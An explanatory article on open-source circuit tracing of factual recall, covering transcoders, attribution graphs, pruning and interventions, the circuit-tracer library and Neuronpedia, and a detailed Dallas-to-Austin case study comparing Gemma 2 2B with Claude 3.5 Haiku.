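# Open-source circuit tracing of factual recall in Gemma and Llama models

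## How attribution graphs trace a fact through a model

Circuit tracing is a method for working out which internal parts of a language model combine to produce a particular output. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram for one prompt in which arrows run from the words of the prompt, through intermediate concepts, to the model's next word. Anthropic published the method in March 2025 and applied it to its own model Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are private. Two months later, participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme, working with the non-profit Decode Research, released circuit-tracer, an open-source library that applies the method to models anyone can download. It first supported two small models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Facts are convenient to study this way because anyone can check the answer and can often guess the steps that should lead to it.

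### From a prompt to a fact

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In factual recall, the next token completes a fact. Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has recalled the fact if it assigns most of the probability to "basketball". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), which introduced the attribution-graph method, tested this prompt on an 18-layer research model, which assigned 65% to "basketball". The word doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model must have learned the connection in training.

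Each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector, and the running total at each token position is called the residual stream. A layer has two parts. The attention part copies information from earlier positions to later ones, using a set of weights called the attention pattern that determines how much each position takes from each of the others. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on one position at a time. It passes the vector through thousands of simple units called neurons and adds the result to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one raw score per token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

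For the Jordan prompt, attention has to carry information from "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", because neither word alone identifies the man. Information about him then has to reach the last position, where the model makes its prediction. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Geva and colleagues that models concentrate information about an entity at the last token of its name. Graphs of factual recall therefore tend to have many nodes at that token.

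Following the computation neuron by neuron works badly. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *circuit-tracer*, the paper that describes the library: a single neuron fires for many unrelated concepts, and neurons so often have non-zero values that it is hard to tell when one is really active. The usual explanation for the first problem is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

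### Transcoders

A transcoder gets around this by imitating an MLP with more readable parts. It is an auxiliary network that takes the same input vector x as the MLP and tries to reproduce the MLP's output y in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f holds the activations of the transcoder's features, and ŷ is the transcoder's approximation of y. W_enc, W_dec and the two b terms are learned parameters. Each feature has an encoder vector, a row of W_enc, which determines which inputs activate it, and a decoder vector, a column of W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the output. The function σ sets negative values to zero, and some versions, such as JumpReLU, also set everything below a threshold to zero.

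Training reduces the gap between ŷ and y while keeping the number of active features low, either through a penalty or by allowing only a fixed number to be active. According to Hanna and colleagues, there are often at least 32 times as many features as the input vector has dimensions. Because there are so many features and few are active at once, each tends to stand for one concept, though not always. One of the features that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under "Michael Jordan" responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

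An earlier tool, the sparse autoencoder, learns features by reconstructing its own input activations. It describes what a model represents at some point but doesn't explain the MLP's computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) notes that tracing how one such feature affects another across MLP layers may mean accounting for an infeasible number of neurons. A transcoder instead learns to predict the MLP's output from its input, so researchers can calculate the effect of a feature before the MLP on a feature after it by multiplying vectors.

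Features have no names when training ends, so a researcher labels each one after reading the texts on which it is most active and checking which output tokens its decoder vector pushes up or down. Every "Texas" label in a graph therefore depends on a researcher's judgement. Labelling is easiest for features near the input, which respond to particular words, and near the output, which promote particular words. In the middle layers it involves some guesswork. Even in two-digit addition, where researchers can check every input, Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature for "6 + 9" was one for "the sum ends in 5".

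The equations above describe a per-layer transcoder, or PLT, whose features write only to the output of their own layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, a feature still reads at one layer but writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The copy of the output at layer ℓ is then a sum over features from every layer up to it:

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} f^{ℓ′}

PLTs and CLTs differ most when a model strengthens the same information in layer after layer, as many models do. A PLT has a separate feature for each repetition. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step PLT path of only Copenhagen features, which their CLT reduced to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but may omit part of the model's computation. In the PLT graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in turn, and if the model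 itself works that way, the CLT graph doesn't show it. For a model with L layers, a CLT also needs roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters as a PLT. The first release of circuit-tracer used PLTs.

### Building the graph

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoders produces a replacement model. On its own, it is a mediocre copy of the original because errors in one layer feed into the next. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model gave the same top token as the original on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy ones. The attribution graph therefore uses a version of the replacement model that is corrected separately for each prompt.

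The researcher runs the prompt through the original model and records which features are active, the attention patterns, and the normalisation factors by which each layer rescales its input. The method then holds the patterns and factors fixed. At every layer and position, the transcoder's output ŷ only approximates the MLP's output y, so the method adds the difference, y − ŷ, back as a constant. This difference appears in the graph as an error node, which feeds into other nodes but has no inputs.

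The corrected model's activations and logits exactly match the original's on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models compute their outputs the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

What the freezing buys is linearity. The input to any feature, before σ, is now a plain sum of contributions from tokens, error nodes and earlier features, and each contribution is an edge of the graph. For two features in a PLT, a source s and a target t, the edge is

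edge(s→t) = a_s · (d_sᵀ J e_t)

where a_s is the activation of the source, d_s its decoder vector and e_t the encoder vector of the target. J is a matrix that collects all the fixed routes from one to the other, through the residual stream and through attention. A CLT feature writes to several layers, so its edge adds up one such term for each layer between source and target.

These direct effects take little compute to calculate. A single backward pass from a target, the operation that training uses to find gradients, gives the edges to that target from every earlier node, whereas switching features off one by one would take a separate run for each. The procedure starts with the output tokens and repeats for the active features. Circuit-tracer uses the ten most likely output tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability.

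Because attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show that information about Jordan moved to the last position without showing why attention moved it. Sometimes that reason is the main thing to explain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt". Their graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that attention found it because the word before it was also "Aunt". Neuronpedia (2026), the public site that hosts such graphs, has since added a version that also traces attention.

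Attribution graphs also omit inactive features. If an answer depends on one feature suppressing another, the suppressed feature appears only if a researcher already suspects it and adds it by hand. Each graph covers only one prompt. In a joint report from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare a graph to an execution trace, since it can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin but not directly how the model stores capitals in general.

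### Influence and pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next job is to find the nodes that count. An edge measures only a direct effect, whereas a fact may pass through several features on its way to the output. To get at total effects, the method takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A. Its square, A², gives the combined strength of all two-step paths between any pair of nodes, A³ that of the three-step paths, and so on. Adding them up gives

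B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^-1 − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum comes to an end because edges only run forward, from earlier layers to later ones. A node's influence is its entry in B for the output token, or a probability-weighted average if the graph has several output tokens. Because of the absolute values, a feature that holds the right answer down scores as highly as one that pushes it up. High influence means only that the node matters.

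This example and its numbers are invented. The prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Answering takes two steps because the prompt does not say that Dallas is in Texas. The graph has four nodes: the token "Dallas", a "Texas" feature, the output "Austin", and one error node in place of the many that a real graph would have.

| Node | Share of input from Dallas | From Texas | From error |
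|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.8 | – | 0.2 |
| Austin | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Dallas has a direct influence of 0.3 on Austin and another 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 through Texas, for a total of 0.78. The error node has a direct influence of 0.1 and another 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 through Texas, for a total of 0.22. The direct edge from Dallas to Austin is a shortcut path that bypasses the intermediate fact. The two-step route is stronger in this toy model, but the shortcut still accounts for more than a third of Dallas's total influence.

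Two scores measure how much of the computation the features account for. The replacement score, 0.78 here, is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score is the average fraction of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by the node's influence. Austin gets 0.9 of its input from non-error nodes and has a weight of 1 because it is the output. Texas gets 0.8 and has a weight of 0.6. The average is (0.9 + 0.48) / 1.6, or about 0.86. Completeness is more lenient because a step that the features explain well counts toward the score even if its inputs trace back to error nodes earlier in the graph.

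Pruning uses the same influence values. The algorithm ranks the nodes, keeps the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total influence, and then does likewise with the edges that remain, at about 98%. Ameisen and colleagues report that this typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The thresholds are arbitrary, as they say themselves, and the choice has consequences. For one prompt about an acronym, they give these figures:

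| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness falls because the calculation treats whatever was pruned as error. Lindsey and colleagues do the same for the replacement score, adding each pruned feature's output to the error node at its layer and position. In the invented example, pruning Texas would move its 0.6 into error, and the replacement score would drop from 0.78 to 0.3. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the graph was pruned. Neuronpedia's subgraph scores are stricter still. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines them to count only the features that someone has selected and grouped.

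### Supernodes and interventions

A graph with a few dozen nodes is still hard to interpret, and many of the nodes do nearly the same job. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. These differences don't matter for the acronym, which uses only the word's first letter. Researchers merge such features by hand into a supernode, which they treat as one unit. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering the features automatically but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

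The supernode graph for Michael Jordan has two main paths. One starts at "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of sports in general, including football. The other starts at the name and runs through basketball features, which raise "basketball" and lower "football". Some features, including "Michael Jordan", also connect directly to the answer. On this reading, the model narrows down the answer by combining the two paths, which both raise "basketball", rather than by looking up a single stored sentence.

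So far this is a hypothesis about the replacement model. To test it on the original model, researchers set chosen features to new values while the model runs and observe the effect on later features and the output. Ameisen and colleagues usually set a supernode to the negative of its normal activation, because setting it to zero often changes the prediction too little to be useful. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. In the Jordan case, suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the "basketball" logit and a comparatively small one on the other supernode, as expected if the two act through parallel paths.

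Interventions come in several forms, which answer slightly different questions.

- **Constrained patching** works out the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers once, at the start, and holds them there. The model responds freely only above that range. This stops a feature that writes to many layers from having its effect counted twice, and it is the form that Ameisen and colleagues mostly use, with attention patterns held fixed.
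- **Iterative patching** recomputes the features within the range layer by layer, so that later ones can react to the change. It captures more of the consequences, but the repeated encoding and decoding lets errors build up. In circuit-tracer it is the default.
- **Direct-effects patching** freezes all the other features, leaving only the immediate effect on the output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used it on Qwen-3 models that have to choose "a" or "an" before a word such as "accountant". Boosting the "accountant" features did much less with everything else frozen, so they must work partly through other features.

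Some successful interventions are only weak evidence for a graph. With attention fixed, each edge between features is the direct linear effect of one feature's decoder on another's encoder, so suppressing a feature will almost always confirm the first edge leading from it. If a graph runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin, suppressing the Dallas features will weaken the Texas features more or less automatically. It is more informative to test whether "Austin" also falls, and by about as much as the graph predicts. Most published tests check only the direction of the change, not its size.

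### The findings from Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers studying open models have tried to repeat three findings about recall from Anthropic's companion paper on Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activates features for Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". When the same question is asked in different languages, many of the features in the middle of the model are the same, and language-specific features determine the form of the answer. Features for known names suppress "can't answer" features, which otherwise lead the model to decline.

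## The public release of circuit-tracer and graph hosting on Neuronpedia

To look for these findings in another model, a researcher needs the model's weights, transcoders trained on it, and code that builds the graph. Many models had public weights in early 2025, and Google DeepMind had published transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. But according to Hanna and colleagues, no code for building the graphs was public when they began. Most existing libraries covered a single stage of the work, such as training the auxiliary networks. Only the feature-circuits library could find circuits of features, and it required a dataset of prompts and a measure of the model's performance on it. Open-source work of this kind had also been limited to models with up to 2 billion parameters. Circuit-tracer needs only one prompt and can handle models with up to 14 billion parameters.

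### The release of 29 May 2025

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library and a browser version on Neuronpedia. Michael Hanna, of the University of Amsterdam, and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as Anthropic Fellows. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who were first authors on Anthropic's two papers on the method, mentored them. Decode Research connected the library to Neuronpedia. Johnny Lin led the work on the site, and Curt Tigges led the science. Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia as a public reference for the internals of neural networks, and the site lists Anthropic among its funders.

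For Gemma 2 2B, the fellows used PLTs from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind trained and published in 2024. The set on Neuronpedia has about 16,000 features in each of the model's 26 layers. The fellows trained their own PLTs for Llama 3.2 1B.

The release came with a notebook of worked examples, including multi-step recall and recall of the same fact in different languages. Anthropic also released some graphs that its researchers had not yet analysed, as starting points for others. Neuronpedia displays these alongside the Haiku graphs from Anthropic's paper. Users can compare Gemma with Haiku there, but they can't trace new prompts through Haiku.

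### From a prompt to a shared graph

Neuronpedia features a graph for the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A user can make a graph like it by typing the prompt, pressing a button and waiting a few seconds. In Python it takes two commands, one to load the model with its transcoders and another to trace the prompt.

The user can raise or lower the default limit of ten output tokens. In code, the user can also trace quantities other than a single token's logit. For example, tracing the difference between the logits of "Austin" and "Houston" helps show why the model chose one over the other. Long prompts are harder to trace because the number of active features grows with the length of the text, and the table of edges between them grows even faster. Hanna and colleagues set a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes in the documentation for version 0.5.0 of the library.

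The next step is pruning, and the default thresholds are only starting values. Hanna and colleagues' link to their Dallas graph sets the pruning threshold to 0.6, which hides more of the graph than the default of 0.8.

The user still has to work out what the remaining nodes do. Clicking on a node shows the nodes that contribute most to it and the nodes it contributes most to. For a feature, the same screen also has the example texts and output tokens the user needs for choosing a label, and a box for entering it.

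Unlike a local installation, Neuronpedia supplies provisional feature labels, written by a separate language model. These labels were often poor at first, and Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, described a better way to produce them for the later layers of Gemma 2 2B. One feature in layer 21 had a label that mixed locations, political words and code. The new method, which also considers the tokens a feature promotes, labelled it "cities". Hanna and colleagues include this feature in the Dallas graph's supernode for capital cities, so a user who relied on the old label could easily have overlooked it.

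The user extracts a readable circuit from the graph by pinning the nodes that seem important, which copies them to a separate pane with the edges between them. Holding the G key and clicking several pinned nodes merges them into a supernode, which the user can label.

The page's URL stores all these choices. The published link to the Dallas graph lists 26 pinned nodes and five supernodes. The supernode labelled "Texas" contains six features, all at the position of the word "Dallas", in layers from 4 to 20. Each entry is a string such as 20_15589_9, which means feature 15589 in layer 20 at token position 9. The library needs those three numbers and a new value for the feature to run an intervention. A shared graph is therefore much easier to check than a picture in a paper, because anyone with the link can open the six features, decide whether "Texas" is a fair name for them, and copy them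 into code to switch them off.

Users could intervene on features in code from the start. They can see how the next token's probabilities change or let the model write a longer continuation while the features stay at their new values. The site added a "Steer" button for this in August 2025. It works on single nodes and supernodes, and users can also add a feature that isn't in the graph, such as one for California in the Dallas example.

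Neuronpedia also accepts graphs from other models and other software. Early uploads included a graph of GPT-2 Small from researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and one of a small model called Gelu-4L from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* requires a file that lists the prompt's tokens, the nodes and the weighted edges. If the site doesn't yet have the model, the user must create an entry for it. The pruning settings are optional, although the graph's scores depend on them.

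### What hardware it takes

When people trace circuits in the browser, Neuronpedia's servers do the computing. People who want to write their own experiments can use Google Colab, which runs Python notebooks on Google's machines. Its free tier includes a graphics processor (GPU) with 15 GB of memory, enough for attribution, visualisation and interventions on Gemma 2 2B. For local use, Hanna and colleagues recommend at least 15 GB of GPU memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. As of their 2025 paper, the model had to fit on a single GPU, and the library didn't support the graphics hardware in Apple computers.

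The transcoders are often much larger than the model. By default, circuit-tracer keeps their decoder vectors on disk and loads them only when needed, which reduces the memory requirement to about that of the model alone.

The Llama notebook requires a local GPU and does not run on free Colab, although Llama 3.2 1B has only about half as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B. Hanna and colleagues attribute this to Colab's limited memory without giving details. The model is so small that the transcoders are the more likely cause of the memory shortage.

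### The joint report of August 2025

Lin counted almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by 13 June, about two weeks after the release. Lindsey and colleagues put the total at over 7,000 by early August, so the pace had dropped from more than 300 a day to about 40. Neuronpedia's updates on circuit tracing in November 2025, January 2026 and April 2026 give no newer total. The total is a poor measure of research because it counts every graph that someone generated, including those that nobody went on to analyse.

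The August figure comes from a joint report by 18 researchers at Anthropic, Decode Research, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Lin (2025) announced the report on 6 August in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. It includes replications of Anthropic's work, comparisons of transcoder designs that were divided among four of the teams, and a long list of open questions. The researchers concluded that the replications reproduced many of the original findings, though often with missing or uninterpretable parts, and found the behaviour of small models less "exciting" than Haiku's.

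Two of the groups had written their own code for the graphs. EleutherAI published a library called Attribute, which supports CLTs, and Goodfire built a CLT version for internal use and applied it to GPT-2. An independent implementation like Attribute is useful because a mistake in circuit-tracer could affect every replication that uses it. But the work on factual recall in Gemma has relied mainly on circuit-tracer.

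In the joint report, Lindsey and colleagues mistakenly name "Llama-3.1-1B" as one of the two models in circuit-tracer's first release, which could confuse anyone trying to repeat the work. The model is Llama 3.2 1B, as they write elsewhere in the report. Meta's 3.1 series has no model of that size.

Version 0.2.0 of circuit-tracer, released with the report, added support for CLTs, the type of transcoder Anthropic had used on Haiku. The fellows published CLTs for both original models. Gemma 2 2B has two sets, one with 426,000 features in total and another with 2.5 million, and Llama 3.2 1B has one with 524,000. The smaller Gemma set has about as many features as the Gemma Scope PLTs, so the two are easy to compare.

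Training such networks takes a lot of computing resources, which has limited the choice of models more than the tracing code has. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that storing the activations of every layer of Llama 1B for a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes. Most groups instead keep only a small part of the data at a time and constantly refresh it. CLTs are harder to train than PLTs because all the layers of a CLT must be trained at once, while a PLT can be trained a few layers at a time. EleutherAI released a training library, clt-training, for people with few GPUs.

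Also in August, Neuronpedia added Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. Prompts could have at most 64 tokens, and steering didn't work with it at first. The length limit hardly matters for a one-sentence fact, but it rules out most of the written reasoning that made the model attractive to add.

### Later versions

The paper on circuit-tracer appeared on 9 November 2025 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language. By then the fellows had trained PLTs for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On 12 November, Neuronpedia released an update that bears directly on the case studies. According to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* (2025), graphs now come with their replacement and completeness scores, both for the whole graph and for the part a user has pinned. Before that,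 visitors could view a circuit without seeing how much of the computation it left out. A new "Remix" button lets users edit the prompt of an existing graph and trace it again. For Gemma 2 2B, they can also switch between PLTs and CLTs on the same prompt. The update also enabled steering for Qwen3 4B.

On 19 December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) introduced interpretability tools for the whole Gemma 3 family. The release notes, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, recommend its transcoders for attribution graphs. The transcoders come in different widths. More features per layer give a richer analysis, but tracing can then require very large computing resources, so the notes suggest that users may prefer 16,000 features per layer to 262,000.

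Circuit-tracer could not yet handle Gemma 3 because it relied on TransformerLens, a library that works only with the model designs its developers have added. Circuit-tracer 0.3.1 added nnsight as an alternative. Nnsight is slower and uses more memory, but it works with any language model in Hugging Face's Transformers library once the user has written a short mapping of the model's parts. On 28 January, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) announced both this change and Gemma 3 tracing on Neuronpedia in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. As they say, the code is no longer limited to select models, but a graph still requires transcoders for the model being traced, and most models have none.

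In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) reported in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Hanna and Zheng Zhao had added support for Top-K transcoders, which allow a fixed number of features to be active. A group at Meta had trained some of these for its own study. The same update added graphs to the site that trace attention, but only for Qwen3 1.7B.

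Version 0.5.0 covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in base and instruction-tuned forms, and adds a CLT for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. Its documentation cites the library at an address belonging to Decode Research, whereas the 2025 paper used a different account, safety-research. The copy of version 0.5.0 on the Python Package Index comes from a user's fork of the repository. A careful replication of an older result should therefore record both the version and where it came from.

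Lin's *Introducing: interp-engine* (2026) describes new software, released on 31 August, that runs circuit tracing and Neuronpedia's other production work. In late 2026 the site still listed Circuit Tracer among its featured tools, along with several newer interpretability methods.

### Why Gemma has more case studies than Llama

The browser version offered only Gemma 2 2B for the first two months and has never offered Llama 3.2 1B. The site's model list in late 2026 has three other Llama models. The table gives the dates by which each model was available.

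| Model | In code | In the browser |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | May 2025 | May 2025 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | May 2025 | None announced |
| Qwen3 4B | August 2025 | August 2025 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | November 2025 | April 2026, with attention |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 8B and 14B | November 2025 | None announced |
| Gemma 3 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Version 0.5.0 | None announced |

Someone with a laptop could get a graph for a Gemma prompt within seconds, with provisional labels already on many of the features. To trace a Llama prompt, they would need a suitable GPU and some Python, and would then have to label the features from scratch. This difference in effort probably explains most of the imbalance between the two models. Nothing suggests that researchers chose Gemma because it recalls facts in a more typical way.

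As a result, much of the evidence about recall in open models comes from one model, which Lindsey and colleagues call "relatively weak", and often from one set of PLTs. When a Gemma graph differs from the corresponding Haiku graph, the cause may be the model's size, its training or the transcoders. A Llama graph of the same fact can help show whether the difference is specific to Gemma.

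## Dallas, Texas, Austin: a two-step fact in Gemma 2 2B

Researchers have published a graph and a swap test for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in both Haiku and Gemma 2 2B. Anthropic used the question as the introductory example in its paper on Haiku, and the fellows used it as the first case study in their paper on circuit-tracer.

### The result in Claude 3.5 Haiku

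Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it assigned "Austin" a probability of 98%. Haiku might have worked this out in two steps, or it might have memorised the ending of a similar sentence in training. The correct answer fits both explanations, so the researchers traced the prompt with a 30-million-feature CLT and grouped the important features by hand.

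The groups are looser than their labels suggest. "Capital" includes four features that respond most strongly to the word, and others that respond to the idea in other languages. One of these others is active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province. Each "Texas" feature represents a particular Texan topic, and the features represent the state only as a group. One "say Austin" feature is active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but it belongs in that group because it strongly promotes the token "Austin".

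In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, with some help from "state" features. Separately, "capital" features activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. Texas and "say a capital" then promote "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin". The graph also has a shortcut edge from Dallas to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku does reason in two steps here and also uses the shortcut.

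They tested this by setting one group at a time to −2 times its normal activation. They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Inhibiting Dallas reduced the Texas features to zero and split most of the probability between two other state capitals, Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Inhibiting "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged, but the top answer became "Texas", at 66%. Inhibiting "state" had little effect, leaving "Austin" at 91%.

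The swap test used a second prompt, with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", in which a group of California features appeared where the Texas features had been. Inhibiting the Texas features and activating the California ones on the Dallas prompt changed the answer to Sacramento, as expected if the answer depends on which state the model represents. Repeats of the test used features from four other prompts, which asked about the places containing Savannah, Vancouver, Shanghai and Thessaloniki. The Texas features were set to −2 times their normal activation each time.

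| Features added | Strength | New top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The three places outside the United States needed a push four times as strong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* suggests that their features fit less naturally into the mechanism that the Dallas prompt activates. So a strong enough push can produce the expected capital even with features that the mechanism may not normally use. This matters for Gemma because the multipliers there were larger.

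### The Gemma graph, supernode by supernode

Of the 26 pinned nodes in the Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues link to, 22 are feature nodes. The others are the input tokens "capital", "state" and "Dallas" and the output "Austin". Positions count from 0, which is a marker at the start of the text, and Gemma's 26 layers run from 0 to 25. Nineteen of the feature nodes belong to supernodes:

| Supernode | Token position | Layers of its features |
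|---|---|---|
| Capital | 4, "capital" | 1, 3, 4, 6, 15 |
| State | 7, "state" | 0, 6 |
| Texas | 9, "Dallas" | 4, 7, 14, 16, 19, 20 |
| Preposition followed by place name | 10, "is" | 18, 19 |
| Capital cities / say a capital city | 10, "is" | 7, 16, 17, 21 |

The "capital" and "state" features can't depend on Dallas, which comes later in the sentence. They can represent the kind of answer needed, but not which state the question is about.

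The first Texas feature is in layer 4, at the position of "Dallas". If its label is right, Gemma links the city to its state within its first five layers. The other five Texas features probably repeat the same information, like the Copenhagen features in the earlier PLT example, rather than add further steps of reasoning. Unlike Haiku's graph, this one has no supernode for Dallas, which appears only as an input token.

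Feature 15589 in layer 20 is one of the six Texas features at "Dallas". It also appears in the graph at the last position, "is", as a separate node outside the supernode. The information about Texas that attention copies from "Dallas" to "is" thus seems to arrive in much the same form.

At the last position, the four "capital city" features play roughly the same role as Haiku's "say a capital" group. The other supernode's label is odd because it refers to a preposition, and the token at this position, "is", is not one. The label presumably describes the text where the supernode's two features are usually active. In this prompt, they probably make place names in general more likely.

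Two more feature nodes at "is" have no supernode. In one version of the link, the layer 18 node has the label "state/regional government" and the layer 23 node has the label "Cities and states names (say Austin)". The layer 23 node is the closest match in the pinned graph to Haiku's "say Austin" group, although its label suggests that it also promotes many other place names.

The joint report of August 2025 describes the same two routes to the answer as in Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues traced a reworded prompt, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", and found that Gemma first activated Texas features and then "say Austin" features. They also found paths directly from Dallas to Austin, but don't report what share of the influence each route carries.

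The new word order makes the evidence for a separate Texas step somewhat stronger. In the original prompt, "capital" comes before "Dallas", so a supposed Texas feature at "Dallas" could be part of a memorised response to the whole question. The reworded prompt puts "capital" after "Dallas", so the Texas features there, whatever they represent, can't depend on a request for a capital that the model hasn't read yet.

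*Attribution Graphs for Dummies* is a video introduction to reading such graphs. Lin describes it as a two-part YouTube series on how to generate and analyse circuits, hosted by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire.

### Swapping Texas for California

Hanna and colleagues also traced the Oakland version of the prompt in Gemma and found a node for California. Much of the rest of the graph can stay the same when the city changes. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compared the Dallas and Oakland graphs using automatic grouping and reported that early-layer features carry over far better than the late ones that promote a particular answer.

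In the Dallas prompt, Hanna and colleagues multiplied the Texas features at the "Dallas" position by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their original value. They used constrained patching on layers 16 to 21, a range chosen to be late enough for all the altered features to have an effect. This leaves only the last four layers to respond freely.

They give the five most likely tokens before and after the swap. For a token missing from one of the lists, the table shows the highest probability it could have had.

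| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | at most 0.036 | 0.303 |
| San | at most 0.036 | 0.112 |
| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| the | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| Texas | 0.041 | at most 0.041 |
| Fort | 0.036 | at most 0.041 |

Before the swap, "Austin" was at least 12 times as likely as "Sacramento". Afterwards, "Sacramento" was about 3.5 times as likely as "Austin". The probability of "not" stayed the same and that of "the" fell only slightly, so the intervention mostly changed which place the model named and had little effect on whether it named one. The intervention was not very precise, though, since "San" is probably the start of a Californian city such as San Francisco or San Diego, neither of which is the capital. Gemma makes a similar mistake without any intervention, as "Fort" is probably the start of Fort Worth, the city next to Dallas.

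Two inconsistencies in the paper matter to anyone repeating the experiment. The first is in the prompt. The text gives it as "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but the heading of the probability chart has "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The chart heading is probably the mistake, because the second most likely token was "not", which follows naturally after "is" but hardly at all after "in". Haiku also had "not" among its top tokens for the prompt ending in "is". Running both versions would be an easy way to check.

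The second inconsistency concerns the set of transcoders. Hanna and colleagues write that they used the CLT with 2.5 million features, but Neuronpedia lists the graph they link to under the Gemma Scope PLTs, which have about 16,000 features per layer. The feature numbers fit Neuronpedia's listing, since none of the pinned features has a number higher than 15,589. The larger CLT has about 98,000 features per layer, according to Hanna and Piotrowski's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*. Only about a sixth of those have numbers that low, so it is practically impossible that all the pinned features would. The smaller CLT that Hanna and colleagues list, with 426,000 features, also has about 16,000 per layer, so the feature numbers can't rule it out, and the only evidence against it is Neuronpedia's listing.

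The most likely explanation is that the link leads to an older graph, made before circuit-tracer supported CLTs. The swap may well have used the CLT, as the paper states. If so, the six Texas features in the linked graph are not the ones that Hanna and colleagues multiplied by −4. A feature's number identifies it only within its own set of transcoders, so copying the six numbers into code that loads the CLT would change six unrelated features.

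### Suppressing one step at a time

Neuronpedia's demonstration of its "Steer" button, also from August 2025, uses the same example. Lin suppressed two supernodes in the Gemma graph, one at a time. With "capital" suppressed, the model answered "Texas", the right state but not a capital. With "Texas" suppressed, it answered "Albany", the capital of New York.

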